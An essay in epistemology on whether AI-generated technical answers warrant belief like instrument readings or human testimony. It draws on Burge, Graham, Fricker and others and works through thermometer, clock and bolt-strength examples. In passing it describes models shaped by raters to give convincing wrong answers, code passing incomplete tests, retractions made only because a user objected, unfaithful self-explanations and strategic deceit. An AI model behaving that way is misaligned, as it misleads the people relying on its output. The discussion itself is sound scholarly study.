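# Whether people can rely on AI-generated technical testimony as they rely on instruments

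## Perception, instruments and testimony as sources of belief

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and when beliefs are justified, have traditionally sorted beliefs by their source. Some come from a person's own mind, through memory, introspection and reasoning. Others come from outside, through the senses and, though this is disputed, through other people's words. Measuring devices don't fit neatly into this scheme. Freiman (2023) points out in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* that most epistemologists have treated beliefs from devices as a matter of perception and inference, without giving them their own category.

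AI systems have made the question more pressing because they now produce mathematical proofs, readings of medical scans, summaries of documents and assessments of the safety of other AI systems. The term AI output covers any statement in words, numbers or symbols that an AI system produces and someone may take as true. People rarely check all of this output, just as they rarely check a thermometer or a doctor. Whether they are entitled to believe it in the same way depends on what entitles them to believe thermometers and doctors.

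### One temperature, three sources

A person who wants to know how cold it is outside can step out and feel the air, read a thermometer, or ask a neighbour who has just come in. All three methods usually work, but they fail in different ways.

Skin responds to the rate at which the body loses heat. Wind and damp therefore make air feel colder than it is, and someone who leaves a hot kitchen will misjudge a mild evening. She can wait a few minutes and try again, but the wind will still affect her skin, so a thermometer would be a better check.

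Sunlight on the thermometer's casing can also heat the sensor well above the air temperature. An ageing part can shift every reading by two degrees with no outward sign, and the reader can mistake one scale for another. To check the thermometer, she can put the probe in a glass of crushed ice and water, where it should read 0 °C, or compare it with a second thermometer hung in the shade.

The neighbour got his figure from his skin or from a thermometer, so it may contain any of these errors. He may also misremember, exaggerate or lie. She can ask him how he found out, or she can ask somebody else, though a second person adds little if he read the same thermometer in the same sun. She needs an independent check, which tests an output by a route whose errors do not share a cause with those of its source.

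### Warrant, reliability and defeat

Testimony has a wider meaning in philosophy than in law. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, it occurs whenever one person tells something to someone else, so a neighbour's remark about the cold is testimony. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), the dominant problem is when someone's word alone is enough to justify a hearer's belief, given that speakers are sometimes wrong or insincere. Reductionists hold that trust in testimony must rest on perception, memory and inference, while Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century and Tyler Burge in recent decades argued that testimony can justify belief without that support. An instrument-based belief, by contrast, is one formed by relying on a device's reading.

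In *Entitlement*, Burge distinguishes two types of warrant, his term for the property that makes a belief good enough to contribute to knowledge. Justification is warrant that rests on the believer's reasons, while entitlement is warrant without reason. A small child who sees a dog is entitled to believe that a dog is there, although she could not defend her reliance on her eyesight. Burge thinks that philosophers have over-intellectualised such beliefs, partly because they wanted to answer the sceptic, and that nobody has to refute scepticism to know what is in front of them. An entitled belief must still come from a competence that connects beliefs of that type with their subject matter by more than accident, though the believer need not know that she has this competence.

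Either type of warrant can be lost to a defeater, which is information that removes a person's entitlement to a belief. A defeater may count against the belief itself, as when three other thermometers show a much lower temperature, or against the source, as when someone notices that the thermometer hangs in full sun. In the second case the reading may still be correct, but the person can no longer rely on it.

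Reliability is the share of a source's outputs that are true, for a given task in given conditions. Suppose a thermometer gives 990 correct readings out of 1,000 indoors and 5 out of 10 in severe frost. It is right 98.5 per cent of the time overall (995 out of 1,010), but only half the time for a mountaineer who consults it in severe frost. Every reading belongs to many groups of readings, some broad and some narrow, and the reliability varies with the group one picks. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It has no agreed theoretical solution, but in practice people do well to choose the group that most resembles their intended use.

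A high success rate can warrant a belief without giving knowledge. Burge gives the example of drawing a ball from a collection in which one knows that nine-tenths of the balls are red. One has warrant to believe that the first ball will be red, but even if it is, one may not have known it, because the statistics had nothing to do with that particular ball. A thermometer reading is different, because the air temperature at the time helped to cause it.

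### Three accounts of belief from instruments

Keith Lehrer places the heaviest demands on the person who reads the device. As Freiman summarises his account, she knows something through an instrument only if she accepts that the instrument is trustworthy and that its output is true, has a trustworthy basis for evaluating that output, and can defend it against objections. Reading glasses are an easy case because they only aid her eyes, which she already accepts as trustworthy. A microscope gives her information that she could not otherwise get, so she must also accept the theory behind it. If two people read the same correct figure from a gauge but only one of them understands the gauge, then on Lehrer's view only that person knows that the figure is correct.

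Freiman objects that Lehrer never settles how much of a device's inner workings a person must understand. If people must understand a great deal, few of them know the temperature from a digital thermometer, since few could explain how its sensor works. If they need to understand very little, it is hard to see which objections they could answer. The problem is worse for more complex devices. Even the developers of a large AI system can only partly explain why it produced one answer and not another.

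Ernest Sosa holds that people neither have nor need a rational basis for trusting their senses, which he calls "a gift of natural evolution", but that they do need one for trusting instruments. They get it by induction from an instrument's track record. The more often a person finds that a device gives true readings, the more support she has for its reliability, until she relies on it as a matter of course. Sosa counts language among the instruments. A hearer has no direct access to a speaker's mind, so even testimony reaches her through a medium that she must trust at least implicitly.

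The weak point, which Freiman also notes, is how she finds out that the readings were true. Using the device is not enough to show her this. Someone who has looked at a garden thermometer every morning for ten years, but has never compared it with anything, has no record of whether its readings were correct. Any record she does build up covers only that device and the conditions in which she checked it, so if the manufacturer changes the sensor but keeps the casing, she has to start again.

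Alan Millar doubts that people reason from a record at all. In *Knowledge and Reasons for Belief*, he discusses someone trained to use a clinical thermometer who can tell that a patient has a temperature of 38 degrees. She is committed to the generalisation that readings from properly applied thermometers indicate the patient's temperature, but she need not have evidence for it. She has a technique, which Millar compares with learning to tell from wet streets that it has rained. People learn to distinguish the wetness left by rain from the kind left by a hydrant or someone washing a car, and they do this without a list of distinguishing features, much as a birdwatcher recognises a goldfinch.

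Millar uses an imagined community to show that the ability does not depend on a true generalisation. In this community, a certain style of house marks the home of a police officer, and somebody alters the style when no officer lives there. The same style means nothing in other places, which the locals have never heard of. A local who believes that every house in this style belongs to an officer is wrong, but can still tell where officers live in the community. Abilities of this kind produce knowledge only in environments where the sign and the fact go together, so a person who moves elsewhere may lose the ability without noticing any change in how things look.

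Millar extends the idea to testimony. When the departmental secretary telephones to say that a student urgently wants to see him, he knows it at once. That requires her to be highly reliable on such matters and him to have become attuned, through experience, to her reliability and her way of communicating. This is plausible for colleagues, but it also suggests a risk with AI output. Over many years, readers have learned to associate precise, orderly technical prose with a knowledgeable writer, in an environment where such prose was hard to produce without the knowledge. A program that writes this way whether or not it is correct changes that environment, and readers may no longer be able to recognise a knowledgeable source by its prose.

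Lehrer, Sosa and Millar concentrate on the individual user, but most users depend on designers, manufacturers and inspectors whom they never meet. Goldberg's *Epistemically engineered environments* builds an account around this dependence. On this account, social practices entitle people to expect certain things of those who design and make instruments, and a failure to meet those expectations can defeat a user's justification even if she knows nothing about it. Goldberg applies this to an old puzzle in which a person glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right. If there is a practice of maintaining public clocks, he thinks, her belief may lack justification because somebody neglected a duty on which she was relying. He does not conclude that a clock is a sort of speaker, though. *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief* (2012) argues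 that relying on another person is distinctive in a way that relying on a mere mechanism is not.

### Instrument calibration

The record that Sosa asks for usually comes from a laboratory rather than the user. Instrument calibration means comparing a device's readings with a reference standard and correcting them. A reference standard is the measurement or finding used to score the outputs. To calibrate a thermometer, a technician puts it in a stirred bath beside a more accurate one and notes the difference between them at several temperatures. If the thermometer reads 20.4 °C when the more accurate one reads 20.0 °C, the user subtracts 0.4 °C from readings near that temperature.

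The better thermometer needs calibration too, so its owner has it compared with a still better one. The comparisons continue up to a national measurement institute, which tests its own thermometers against physical events that occur at fixed temperatures. For example, ice, liquid water and water vapour coexist in a sealed cell only at 0.01 °C, and gallium melts at about 29.76 °C. Specialists in measurement call this unbroken chain traceability. Each comparison adds some uncertainty, which the laboratories must estimate and carry forward. The chain avoids circularity because it ends in the behaviour of a substance rather than another reading that someone has to trust.

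An instrument's calibration applies to a particular range and, because sensors drift, for a limited period. It also requires a reference standard, which only some AI outputs have. A tissue sample can show whether a shadow on a scan was cancer, but the only standard for a summary of a long report is often another reader's judgement. AI researchers also use the term "confidence calibration" for the match between a system's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. For example, a system does well on this measure if it gives a hundred answers with 90 per cent confidence and ninety of them are correct.

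### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Given some text, it computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. Developers set the numbers by running the program over an enormous body of writing and repeatedly adjusting them to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. To generate an answer, the program selects a likely fragment, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same question can receive different answers. Nothing in this procedure compares the finished sentence with the thing it describes. The output is often true because the training text contained many true statements and because regularities in the world produce regularities in writing. Many current systems can also run a search, execute code or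 query a database before they answer, and the results become part of the text from which they continue. A model that fetches a reading from a weather station therefore has a causal link to today's temperature that a model answering from its training alone lacks.

Developers then train the model further on its own answers. In this method, called reinforcement learning, they have the model produce many answers, score them, and adjust its numbers so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Human raters may compare two answers and choose the one they prefer, and developers often train a second model to predict those choices so that they can score far more answers than people could read. In mathematics and programming, an automatic test can compare the final result with a known solution or run the code. Training reduces the mistakes that raters can recognise, but if they cannot tell a convincing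 wrong answer from a correct one, both score equally well and both become more likely. Raters' preferences therefore affect what the model says, whereas a thermometer's reading does not depend on whether anyone likes it. Style has less influence on automatic tests, but a program can pass an incomplete test without doing the job.

### Conditions of unchecked reliance

The following six conditions are drawn from the accounts above, though none of the philosophers lists them in this form. They apply to sources that people believe without a separate check each time. If Burge is right about entitlement, people don't have to test their own eyesight against these conditions, but an AI system is not exempt at the outset.

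1. Someone has measured an error rate for the task and version in use. This is Sosa's inductive record, with a reference standard to show which outputs were true. The generality problem is the reason for specifying the task and version.

2. The output changes when the fact changes. Freiman illustrates Millar's view with a fuel gauge: the quantity of petrol in the tank causes the needle to stand where it does. A needle stuck at half would be right whenever the tank was half full, and would be useless.

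3. Failures show. A blank display, or a reading of 90 °C in a bedroom, gives the user a defeater. A reading that is two degrees out gives her nothing to notice.

4. Performance is stable across uses and versions. Without stability, last month's error rate does not describe today's device, and a user's trained eye may be attuned to a product that no longer exists.

5. The approval of readers or testers has not shaped the source. There is a human precedent in the historian Steven Shapin's study of seventeenth-century English science, which Freiman describes. Investigators took a gentleman's word partly because he was free of the economic pressures that might lead others to shade the truth. If this condition fails, the measured error rate becomes doubtful as well, since the testers may have approved the very errors they were meant to count.

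6. Someone is answerable for errors. Goldberg's users may rely on an instrument they do not understand because they may expect its makers and maintainers to do their part. The expectation has little behind it if nobody has to investigate a wrong reading, correct the device and warn the other people who use it.

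## The argument that words can be trusted as the senses are

People are entitled to believe what they see without a record of how accurate their eyesight is. Some philosophers hold that the same is true of what other people tell them. If these philosophers are right, and if an AI system's answer is enough like a person's word, a reader could accept the answer without knowing how often the system errs. The six conditions would then matter only if she had reason to doubt the answer.

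### Hume and Reid

David Hume took the opposite view in his essay on miracles in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He held that people's only reason to believe witnesses is their experience that reports usually match the facts, so a hearer should give a report only as much weight as that experience supports. He thought a report deserves less weight when witnesses contradict one another, have an interest in the matter, or speak hesitantly or too forcefully.

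Thomas Reid argued in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that people trust speakers from the start and that experience only restrains this trust. He described two matching dispositions. Speakers naturally tend to tell the truth and need a motive to lie, and hearers tend to believe what they are told, which he called the principle of credulity. He reasoned that if credulity came from experience, small children would have the least of it, but they believe almost anything and grow more careful as they learn that people deceive. Reid thus gave words the status that Sosa gives only to the senses.

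Hume's followers are called reductionists, and Reid's are called non-reductionists. Peter Graham's *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (2016) illustrates the disagreement with a stranger who says that she grew up in Spokane, in Washington State, and that its weather is nothing like Seattle's. Her hearer has no evidence about whether she is trustworthy. Non-reductionists think he may believe her, while reductionists think he should suspend belief until he has reason to think she is sincere and competent.

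Hume's demand is hard to meet in full. The hearer could look up the rainfall in Spokane, but he would then be relying on the people who measured and published it. C. A. J. Coady pressed this difficulty in *Testimony* (1992), arguing that hardly anyone has checked more than a tiny share of the reports they accept, and that the common experience to which Hume appeals consists largely of other people's reports. Reid's observation about children shows that people begin by believing, but it doesn't establish that they are entitled to. Burge tried to explain what entitles them.

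### Burge's Acceptance Principle

In *Content Preservation* (1993), Burge defended the Acceptance Principle. It entitles a person to accept anything that she understands and that someone presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Assertion is the standard way to present something as true, but reporting, informing and certifying also count.

In Graham's reconstruction, the argument begins with intelligibility. Wind can scratch lines in sand, but a statement that could be true or false requires a source that has beliefs and intentions, deals with the world, and uses reasons. An intelligible statement is therefore a sign of a rational source.

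The next premise connects rationality with truth. A rational being has perception, memory and reasoning, which produce mostly true beliefs in normal conditions and allow it to correct its mistakes. When it exercises reason, it also avoids asserting things it is not competent to judge. A rational source is therefore a sign of truth, and so is an intelligible statement, because it indicates a rational source. Both signs can mislead, so the principle allows for stronger reasons not to accept a statement.

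The obvious gap in this argument is that a rational being can have excellent reasons to lie. Graham admits that for a long time he did not see why a rational source should be truthful as well as well informed. Burge tries to close this gap by arguing that one of reason's functions is to present the truth regardless of anyone's special interests. A liar may be acting sensibly, given what she wants, but she is setting one function of reason against another. A hearer may presume that no special interests are at work unless he has some sign that they are.

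The hearer doesn't have to think about any of this to be entitled to her belief. Her entitlement does depend on reliability, but only on reliability in normal conditions. For Burge, these are roughly the conditions that explain how an ability came to exist. For understanding speech, they include the circumstances in which human beings evolved language and those in which each person learned her own. Someone listening to a habitual liar is not in normal conditions, but she is still entitled to believe him as long as she has no reason to suspect this.

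An entitled belief may still fall short of knowledge. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, gives the example of Sally, who knows that 65,537 is prime and tells Rick. Rick gains a warrant of his own by understanding and accepting what she says, and he would have it even if she were guessing. But whether he knows the number is prime also depends on the warrant that Sally, or someone earlier in the chain of testimony, has for the claim.

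### Mary and the clock

Clocks are a good test of this argument because people believe them as readily as they believe each other. In *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, Christensen and Kornblith (1997) compare a case in which Mary tells Ben that it is three o'clock with one in which he learns this by looking at a clock. He makes no conscious inference in either case, and both Mary's words and the numerals on the clock represent the time by convention. Burge wrote that the relation between words and their subject matter is not an ordinary causal one because it "involves a mind". Christensen and Kornblith reply that a clock's relation to the time involves a clock, and that nobody thinks this makes the relation less causal.

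Burge (1997), in *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory*, replied that people neither understand nor are entitled to understand a clock's outputs as "intelligible acts of assertion" or as any other expression of reason. The entitlement to believe Mary rests on a connection between assertion, reason and truth. Ben cannot rely on that connection when he reads the clock, however quickly he does so. His belief about the time may be just as secure, but it needs a different basis, such as Sosa's track record or Millar's trained ability. Burge's distinction therefore does not depend on accuracy, since even a muddled neighbour makes assertions and a clock that is right to the second does not.

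Christensen and Kornblith were attacking a bolder thesis than the Acceptance Principle, Burge's claim that some beliefs from testimony have a priori warrant, which gets none of its force from sense experience. Hearers have to perceive words, but Burge compared this with looking at a diagram in geometry, which can trigger someone's understanding of a proof without being evidence for the theorem. Christensen and Kornblith reply that a student who learns he hallucinated the diagram can go on believing Pythagoras's theorem, because the proof is still good. If Ben learns that he hallucinated Mary's remark about a stop sign on the corner, he loses his justification for believing the sign is there.

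Malmgren (2006), in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, also argues that perceiving words does more than trigger understanding. She reads Burge as denying that perception supports beliefs based on testimony, because hearers perceive words but form beliefs about what the speaker said, so the two contents do not match. She objects that many beliefs clearly rest on perception despite such a mismatch. Someone who sees that the lights are on in a professor's office may conclude that the professor is in. She adds that a belief that someone has made a statement rests on a belief about who made it, which the senses must supply.

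Graham defends Burge on both points. Burge never stated a rule about matching contents, and if he had relied on one, he would not have needed his comparison with diagrams. Understanding that somebody has asserted that cats are smaller than elephants is also separate from recognising Phillip as the speaker. The Acceptance Principle applies to all speakers, so the hearer does not need to identify this one to have the basic entitlement. Knowing who is speaking can still provide many defeaters.

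By 2011 Burge had given up the bolder thesis. He had concluded that perceiving words well is part of how people understand speech, so the warrant is always empirical, if "barely" so. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, none of his critics had identified the problem that changed his mind. He kept the Acceptance Principle, which Malmgren had explicitly left out of her discussion.

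### Graham's account of function

Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts that Burge has derived it from the nature of reason. The derivation assumes that anything with a function performs it reliably in normal conditions, and Graham gives biological counterexamples, which he calls effective but not reliable. A rabbit's alarm system has the function of detecting danger, and it keeps enough rabbits alive even if most of its alarms are false. Camouflage can have the function of hiding an animal from predators even if most of the animals get eaten.

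He also compares testimony with memory, which preserves false beliefs just as well as true ones. Even a sincere speaker passes on truths only if her own beliefs are true, and much of what people tell each other comes from what they have seen. Burge once held that perception must, by its nature, be reliable in normal conditions, but has since abandoned that claim. Graham thinks abandoning it leaves a gap in the argument, because sincerity alone cannot make testimony reliable.

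In discussing lying, Graham separates two functions of reason that Burge treats as one. Reason may serve to give the reasoner the truth without serving to give it to others. Suppose that two scientists are competing for a prize and the evidence favours one of them. Both ought to believe the result, whatever they stand to gain. But announcing it is an action, and people choose actions for practical reasons. Someone who takes a nap because she wants rest more than a walk has not reasoned badly, and Graham sees no obvious reason to judge differently someone who weighs her options and decides to lie.

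Graham's own version of the analogy, in *Testimonial Entitlement and the Function of Comprehension* (2010), assumes less. Pumping blood is the heart's function because it explains why animals have hearts. Likewise, if people have kept the ability to understand and accept speech partly because it gave them true beliefs, then producing true beliefs is its function, as it is for sight. A hearer whose ability is working normally is entitled to the resulting belief. The account still requires speakers to be reliably truthful in normal conditions. Graham grants that they are, but he thinks contingent facts about human social life may explain why. For instance, people who lie to their neighbours tend to get caught, and a reputation for lying harms them.

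### Fricker's demand that hearers monitor speakers

In *Against Gullibility* (1994), Elizabeth Fricker denies that a hearer may believe a speaker merely because nothing counts against him. She argues that the hearer must monitor the speaker for signs of insincerity and incompetence, and should believe him only if she can judge him trustworthy on the matter. This need not involve an investigation, or even conscious thought. Adults know a good deal about what someone in a given position is likely to know and how people behave when they have something to hide, and they apply this knowledge as they listen.

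Non-reductionists can accept much of this. They can treat sensitivity to the signs of lying as part of normal functioning, since a hearer without it would miss defeaters. They resist the further demand for positive grounds, because small children learn from their parents long before they could have any. The two sides differ most over people like the stranger from Spokane, of whom the hearer has only a brief impression. Fricker's position seems safer where strangers often have a motive to deceive, and Burge's where they rarely do. Both positions assume that the speaker is a person.

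### The premises applied to a language model

Suppose the man asks a language model about Spokane instead, and it produces the same sentence the stranger spoke. He understands it just as easily. The sentence is also in the indicative mood, which Burge regards as the default marker of assertion, so it at least looks like something presented as true. That does not settle whether it is an assertion, with someone responsible for it.

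Burge's premise about rational sources does not exclude machines as such. Graham notes that the argument covers any rational source, whether "a human, a Martian or an intelligent blob". A system that works through a long calculation, finds a mistake and changes its answer looks very much as if it is using reasons. But Burge's rational source also has beliefs and intentions, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have any. A model's fluent prose cannot settle this, because developers trained the model to reproduce the patterns of such prose.

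A reader can infer that the language in the model's sentence about Spokane came from rational people, but not that any of them would endorse the claim. No model would have produced the sentence without residents and meteorologists who had formed beliefs about the city, and perhaps its rational backing comes from the people whose writing the developers used. A printed encyclopedia gets its authority this way, since the printer reproduces what the contributors wrote. Burge calls a process purely preservative if, as Malmgren explains, it passes on a belief with its original warrant and adds nothing of its own. A language model sometimes repeats its sources closely enough to resemble such a process, but it also combines fragments from many texts into statements that none of their writers believed.

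This affects knowledge as well as entitlement. If Rick had asked a model that called 65,537 prime only because the words fitted the pattern, his true belief might have had no suitable warrant behind it. A model that ran a reliable test for primes before answering could provide one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that Burge later extended his work on testimony to computer-aided proofs.

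The step from a rational source to truth is harder to justify. Burge lets hearers presume that special interests are absent because he treats them as the exception. But raters' choices influence a language model's answers in general, so the reader cannot presume that approval ordinarily plays no part. Raters can favour a convincing error without intending to deceive anyone, so a reader who searched the answer for a motive to lie might find nothing suspicious.

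Graham's approach to function suggests looking at which effects explain the model's present form. When developers score answers to mathematical problems against known solutions, they strengthen whatever leads to correct answers, so it is reasonable to say that the system acquires the function of solving such problems correctly. Predicting text and pleasing raters are other functions, and true answers only sometimes serve them. But Graham's rabbit example shows that even a system with the right function may perform it badly, so proof that a developer trained a model for truth does not establish how often its answers are true.

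Suppose the man finds the sentence on a website and assumes a Spokane resident wrote it. Nothing seems unusual and his comprehension is working normally, so on Burge's view he keeps his entitlement even if a model wrote the sentence. Once he learns that a model wrote it, he has reason to think he has left the conditions in which his trust in words developed. Like seeing sun on a thermometer, this gives him a reason to doubt the source but no reason to think the claim is false. The requirement of normal conditions therefore implies that a reader who knows more about the origin of a true sentence may have less right to believe it than one who knows less, until she learns something about the model's accuracy.

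Normal conditions include the circumstances in which a person learns her language, so they could change. A child who learns to read partly from AI output may come to treat it as another ordinary source. On an account like Graham's, she could be entitled to trust the output if it was reliably true in those circumstances. She would not have to establish its reliability herself, but anyone who wanted to know whether she was entitled would have to find out how accurate the output had been.

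Fricker's hearer has fewer signs of unreliability to go on when the speaker is a model. A stranger might hesitate over a street name or turn out to have a financial interest, such as selling houses in Spokane. A model can describe an obscure town as confidently as a famous one, and its explanation of how it reached an answer is generated by the same process as the answer, so it may not be accurate. The reader can still compare the answer with what he knows, or ask again and see whether it changes. These tests of the content are useful, but they draw little on his experience of people. The shortage of signs matters to non-reductionists too, because believing a source until a defeater appears is safe only if defeaters tend to appear when the source is unreliable.

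Hume's view extends most easily to AI output, because a record of accuracy can support belief in any source that has one, but his view never relied on the comparison with the senses. Reid's argument loses half its support, because readers are disposed to believe machine-written text but the machine has no natural disposition to tell the truth. Burge's argument would extend to a system that was rational and also had the function of presenting the truth regardless of what raters or owners preferred, which intelligence alone does not guarantee. Graham's view leaves the most room for AI, because it allows the truthfulness of speakers to depend on contingent facts about their surroundings, which can come to include machines.

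The deciding premise is therefore the one that connects the source to truth. Burge and Graham can assume that human speakers are generally reliable and argue about why. With a language model, someone first has to establish that the version in question is reliable for the task.

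## Whether an AI system's answer is testimony, a reading or neither

An engineer asks a chatbot whether a 12-millimetre steel bolt of grade 8.8, a common high-strength type, will hold a steady pull of 30 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of three tonnes. The chatbot correctly says yes. The bolt's effective cross-section at the thread is about 84 square millimetres, and each square millimetre can carry about 580 newtons without stretching permanently, so the bolt can take about 49 kilonewtons. A bolt of the same size in the weaker grade 4.6 would begin to stretch permanently at about 20 kilonewtons.

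An engineer who asks a chatbot whether a bolt will hold could instead ask a colleague, whose word would be testimony, or use a machine that pulls sample bolts until they give way, whose dial would give a reading. Philosophers disagree about whether the chatbot's answer resembles either. They often conflate three questions: what kind of thing the answer is, whether the engineer can know from it that the bolt will hold, and who is responsible for the claim if the bolt breaks. Answering one does not necessarily settle the others. Passengers know the time from a station clock, and a maintenance firm is responsible for its errors, even though the clock makes no assertions. A gossip makes many assertions, but her listeners may not know any of them to be true.

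### What kind of output it is

Freiman argues that beliefs based on a chatbot's answers need a category besides testimony and instrument readings, and proposes "technology-based beliefs", for beliefs that come from a non-human source but have content in ordinary language. Philosophers who write about instruments usually discuss signs such as the green light on a phone charger. They ask whether the light and the observer's eyes are reliable, but the light has no wording to examine. Those who write about testimony usually assume that a testifier intends to tell someone something, is responsible for its truth, and can betray a hearer's trust as well as disappoint it. A colleague who guessed at the bolt's strength would fit this description, and the engineer would have reason to resent him. Freiman thinks that no part of the description fits a chatbot.

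Freiman rejects the view that a chatbot's answer is the joint testimony of everyone whose writing went into its training data, because those writers did not intend to testify through a chatbot. The answer also differs from a hurricane forecast, where residents rely on meteorologists who have judged a simulation's output. The engineer reads the chatbot's output directly, without an expert judging it first.

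*AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) turns the proposal into a definition. An output is AI-testimony if (1) it states a proposition or allows someone to infer one, (2) an AI system generates it and an algorithm delivers it with no human directly involved, and (3) the recipient experiences it much as she would experience a person's words. The second condition excludes a defibrillator's recorded instructions and a text message from one's brother that a phone reads aloud. The answer about the bolt seems to qualify. But if the chatbot had copied a sentence from the manufacturer's catalogue, the answer would be more like the text message, and a single answer can mix copied and new sentences without marking which are copied. The engineer would want to know which sentences came from the catalogue, because the manufacturer has tested its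 bolts.

On this definition, she gains knowledge by AI-testimony if the output meets the three conditions and is true. Taken literally, that is too generous, because the conditions specify a type of source but do not require it to be reliable. A chatbot that answered at random would give her knowledge whenever it happened to be right. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, makes a similar complaint about technology-based beliefs, for which Freiman had not worked out any conditions of justification.

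How people treat chatbots suggests another way to classify their answers. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, uses a distinction between informants and sources of information that Edward Craig introduced and Miranda Fricker developed. People question an informant and hold her to standards, whereas they check a source of information, such as a thermometer, for calibration but not honesty. Petruzella argues that people treat chatbots as informants in ordinary conversation. The engineer may object that the chatbot has forgotten what was said earlier, accept its apology, and grow annoyed when it contradicts itself.

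Petruzella is mainly concerned with whether people are consistent when they dismiss what AI systems output about their own inner states. People's habits are good evidence about that, but poor evidence about whether a system's figure for a bolt is correct. When a colleague withdraws a figure, he has usually rechecked it or remembered something. A chatbot may generate an apology because the engineer objected, even if its figure was right, so she should not treat the retraction as a correction until she knows how often its retractions are correct.

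Billy Wheeler proposes a different test in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots* (2020). As Iizuka explains it, a machine can testify if it is able to deceive people or withhold information from them depending on the situation. Iizuka doubted that the chatbots then in wide use had this ability. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lists strategic deceit among the failures that researchers are trying to detect and prevent in AI systems. Under Wheeler's test, a chatbot that could hide a bolt's weakness from the engineer would have a better claim to be a testifier than one that could not, even though she would have less reason to believe it.

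Iizuka prefers to classify beliefs by how the recipient takes the output. The engineer regards the chatbot as a testifier if she believes its sentence as it stands, and as an instrument if she uses the sentence as a clue to work out something else. People occasionally treat each other as instruments too. In a well-known story, the investor Joseph Kennedy heard a shoeshine boy recommend buying shares and decided to sell his own. It can be disrespectful to treat a person this way, or to ask him the same question twenty times with small changes to see how his answers vary. Users can do both to a chatbot without disrespect, and millions of them can share what they learn about how it behaves.

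### Whether the engineer can know from it

An instrument can give knowledge even if its readings are false at face value, provided that they vary with the facts in a consistent way. Iizuka keeps a clock ten minutes fast and subtracts ten minutes. Suppose the chatbot always calculates strength from a bolt's full diameter and ignores the thread. It would give the strength of the engineer's bolt as about 66 kilonewtons instead of 49. Once she had noticed the pattern, she could multiply its figures by three-quarters and get close to the correct strength. If the chatbot made the mistake only some of the time, she would not know which figures to correct. Iizuka found such recurring errors in translations by ChatGPT, which often rendered the philosophical term "defeat" with the Japanese word for losing a battle or a lawsuit. A reader who knew the subject could substitute the right term.

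When a recipient takes an AI system's output at face value, she depends on its reliability and on her own ability to spot mistakes. In Iizuka's model, the output is true with probability *a*, and the recipient judges it correctly, whether it is true or false, with probability *b*. The probability that an output she accepts is true is then *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)). If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.9, this is about 93 per cent. Out of 100 outputs, she would accept 54 of the 60 true ones and 4 of the 40 false ones.

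The result depends heavily on how well she rejects false answers. If she still accepted nine-tenths of the true answers but half of the false ones, she would accept 54 true and 20 false, and only 73 per cent of her beliefs would be true. Iizuka does not claim that people filter AI output as well as the first calculation assumes. Users who unconsciously treat a program as a person, for example, may look for the wrong signs of error.

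Another question is whether reliability is enough. Wheeler applies a reliabilist theory to machines. On this theory, a person can get justified beliefs from a machine's testimony only if the machine is reliable. Marchal and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and Google Research, hold that a system can yield justified outputs without understanding or intending anything, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. One example is the machine that pulls bolts apart, which understands nothing about steel.

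In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that language models produce text that resembles truthful writing without any concern for truth. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech by someone who does not care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. They therefore object to calling a model's errors hallucinations, because the word suggests that the model normally perceives the world and has misperceived it this time.

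Indifference to truth is a serious fault in a human adviser because little besides concern for the truth would keep his statements accurate. Training against known answers or using a calculation program can keep a machine's statements accurate without that concern. One could also apply Frankfurt's term "bullshit" to individual outputs instead of whole models. The term would then cover an answer that only sounded calculated, but not one that came from a calculation. This is fairer to the technology, but the two answers may look identical to the engineer.

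A system's indifference to truth still affects how it behaves outside the tasks for which developers rewarded accuracy. Marchal and colleagues observe that current systems do not seek truth for its own sake. A system may run a search to confirm that a citation exists, for example, because its training rewarded this. If developers rewarded a chatbot for correct bolt strengths but never for flagging missing details, it may give a firm answer to a question that omits the bolt's grade, whereas a conscientious colleague would ask for the grade.

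Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, go further than calling models indifferent to truth. They describe a model's text as a random walk through a network of word fragments, where true and false continuations differ only in probability. They divide human judgement into seven stages, which begin with perception, include memory, causal reasoning and monitoring one's own uncertainty, and end with a judgement that reflects one's values. At each stage, they argue, a model has only a statistical substitute. A model assessing a steel joint, for example, has never seen steel stretch and loses nothing if the joint fails.

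The random walk accurately describes how a model selects words, but it doesn't explain what sets the probabilities. If processes inside the model, or a calculation program connected to it, make the correct figure by far the most probable continuation, the walk will nearly always reach that figure. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also claim that language models "lack metacognition entirely", meaning that they cannot monitor their own uncertainty. Marchal and colleagues cite research that found "nascent metacognitive abilities", but add that models often misjudge the limits of their knowledge and tend to be overconfident. The engineer can ask how well the chatbot's stated confidence is calibrated without settling that dispute, because well-calibrated confidence is useful to her whatever produces it.

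Quattrociocchi and colleagues raise a further objection, which applies even when an AI system's answers are accurate. They coin the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. But the engineer does not judge the figures when she looks up a bolt's strength in a printed table, and nobody faults her, because other people tested the steel and reviewed the figures. The objection is strongest when nobody has evaluated the claim or the system that produced it, which is true of only some AI outputs.

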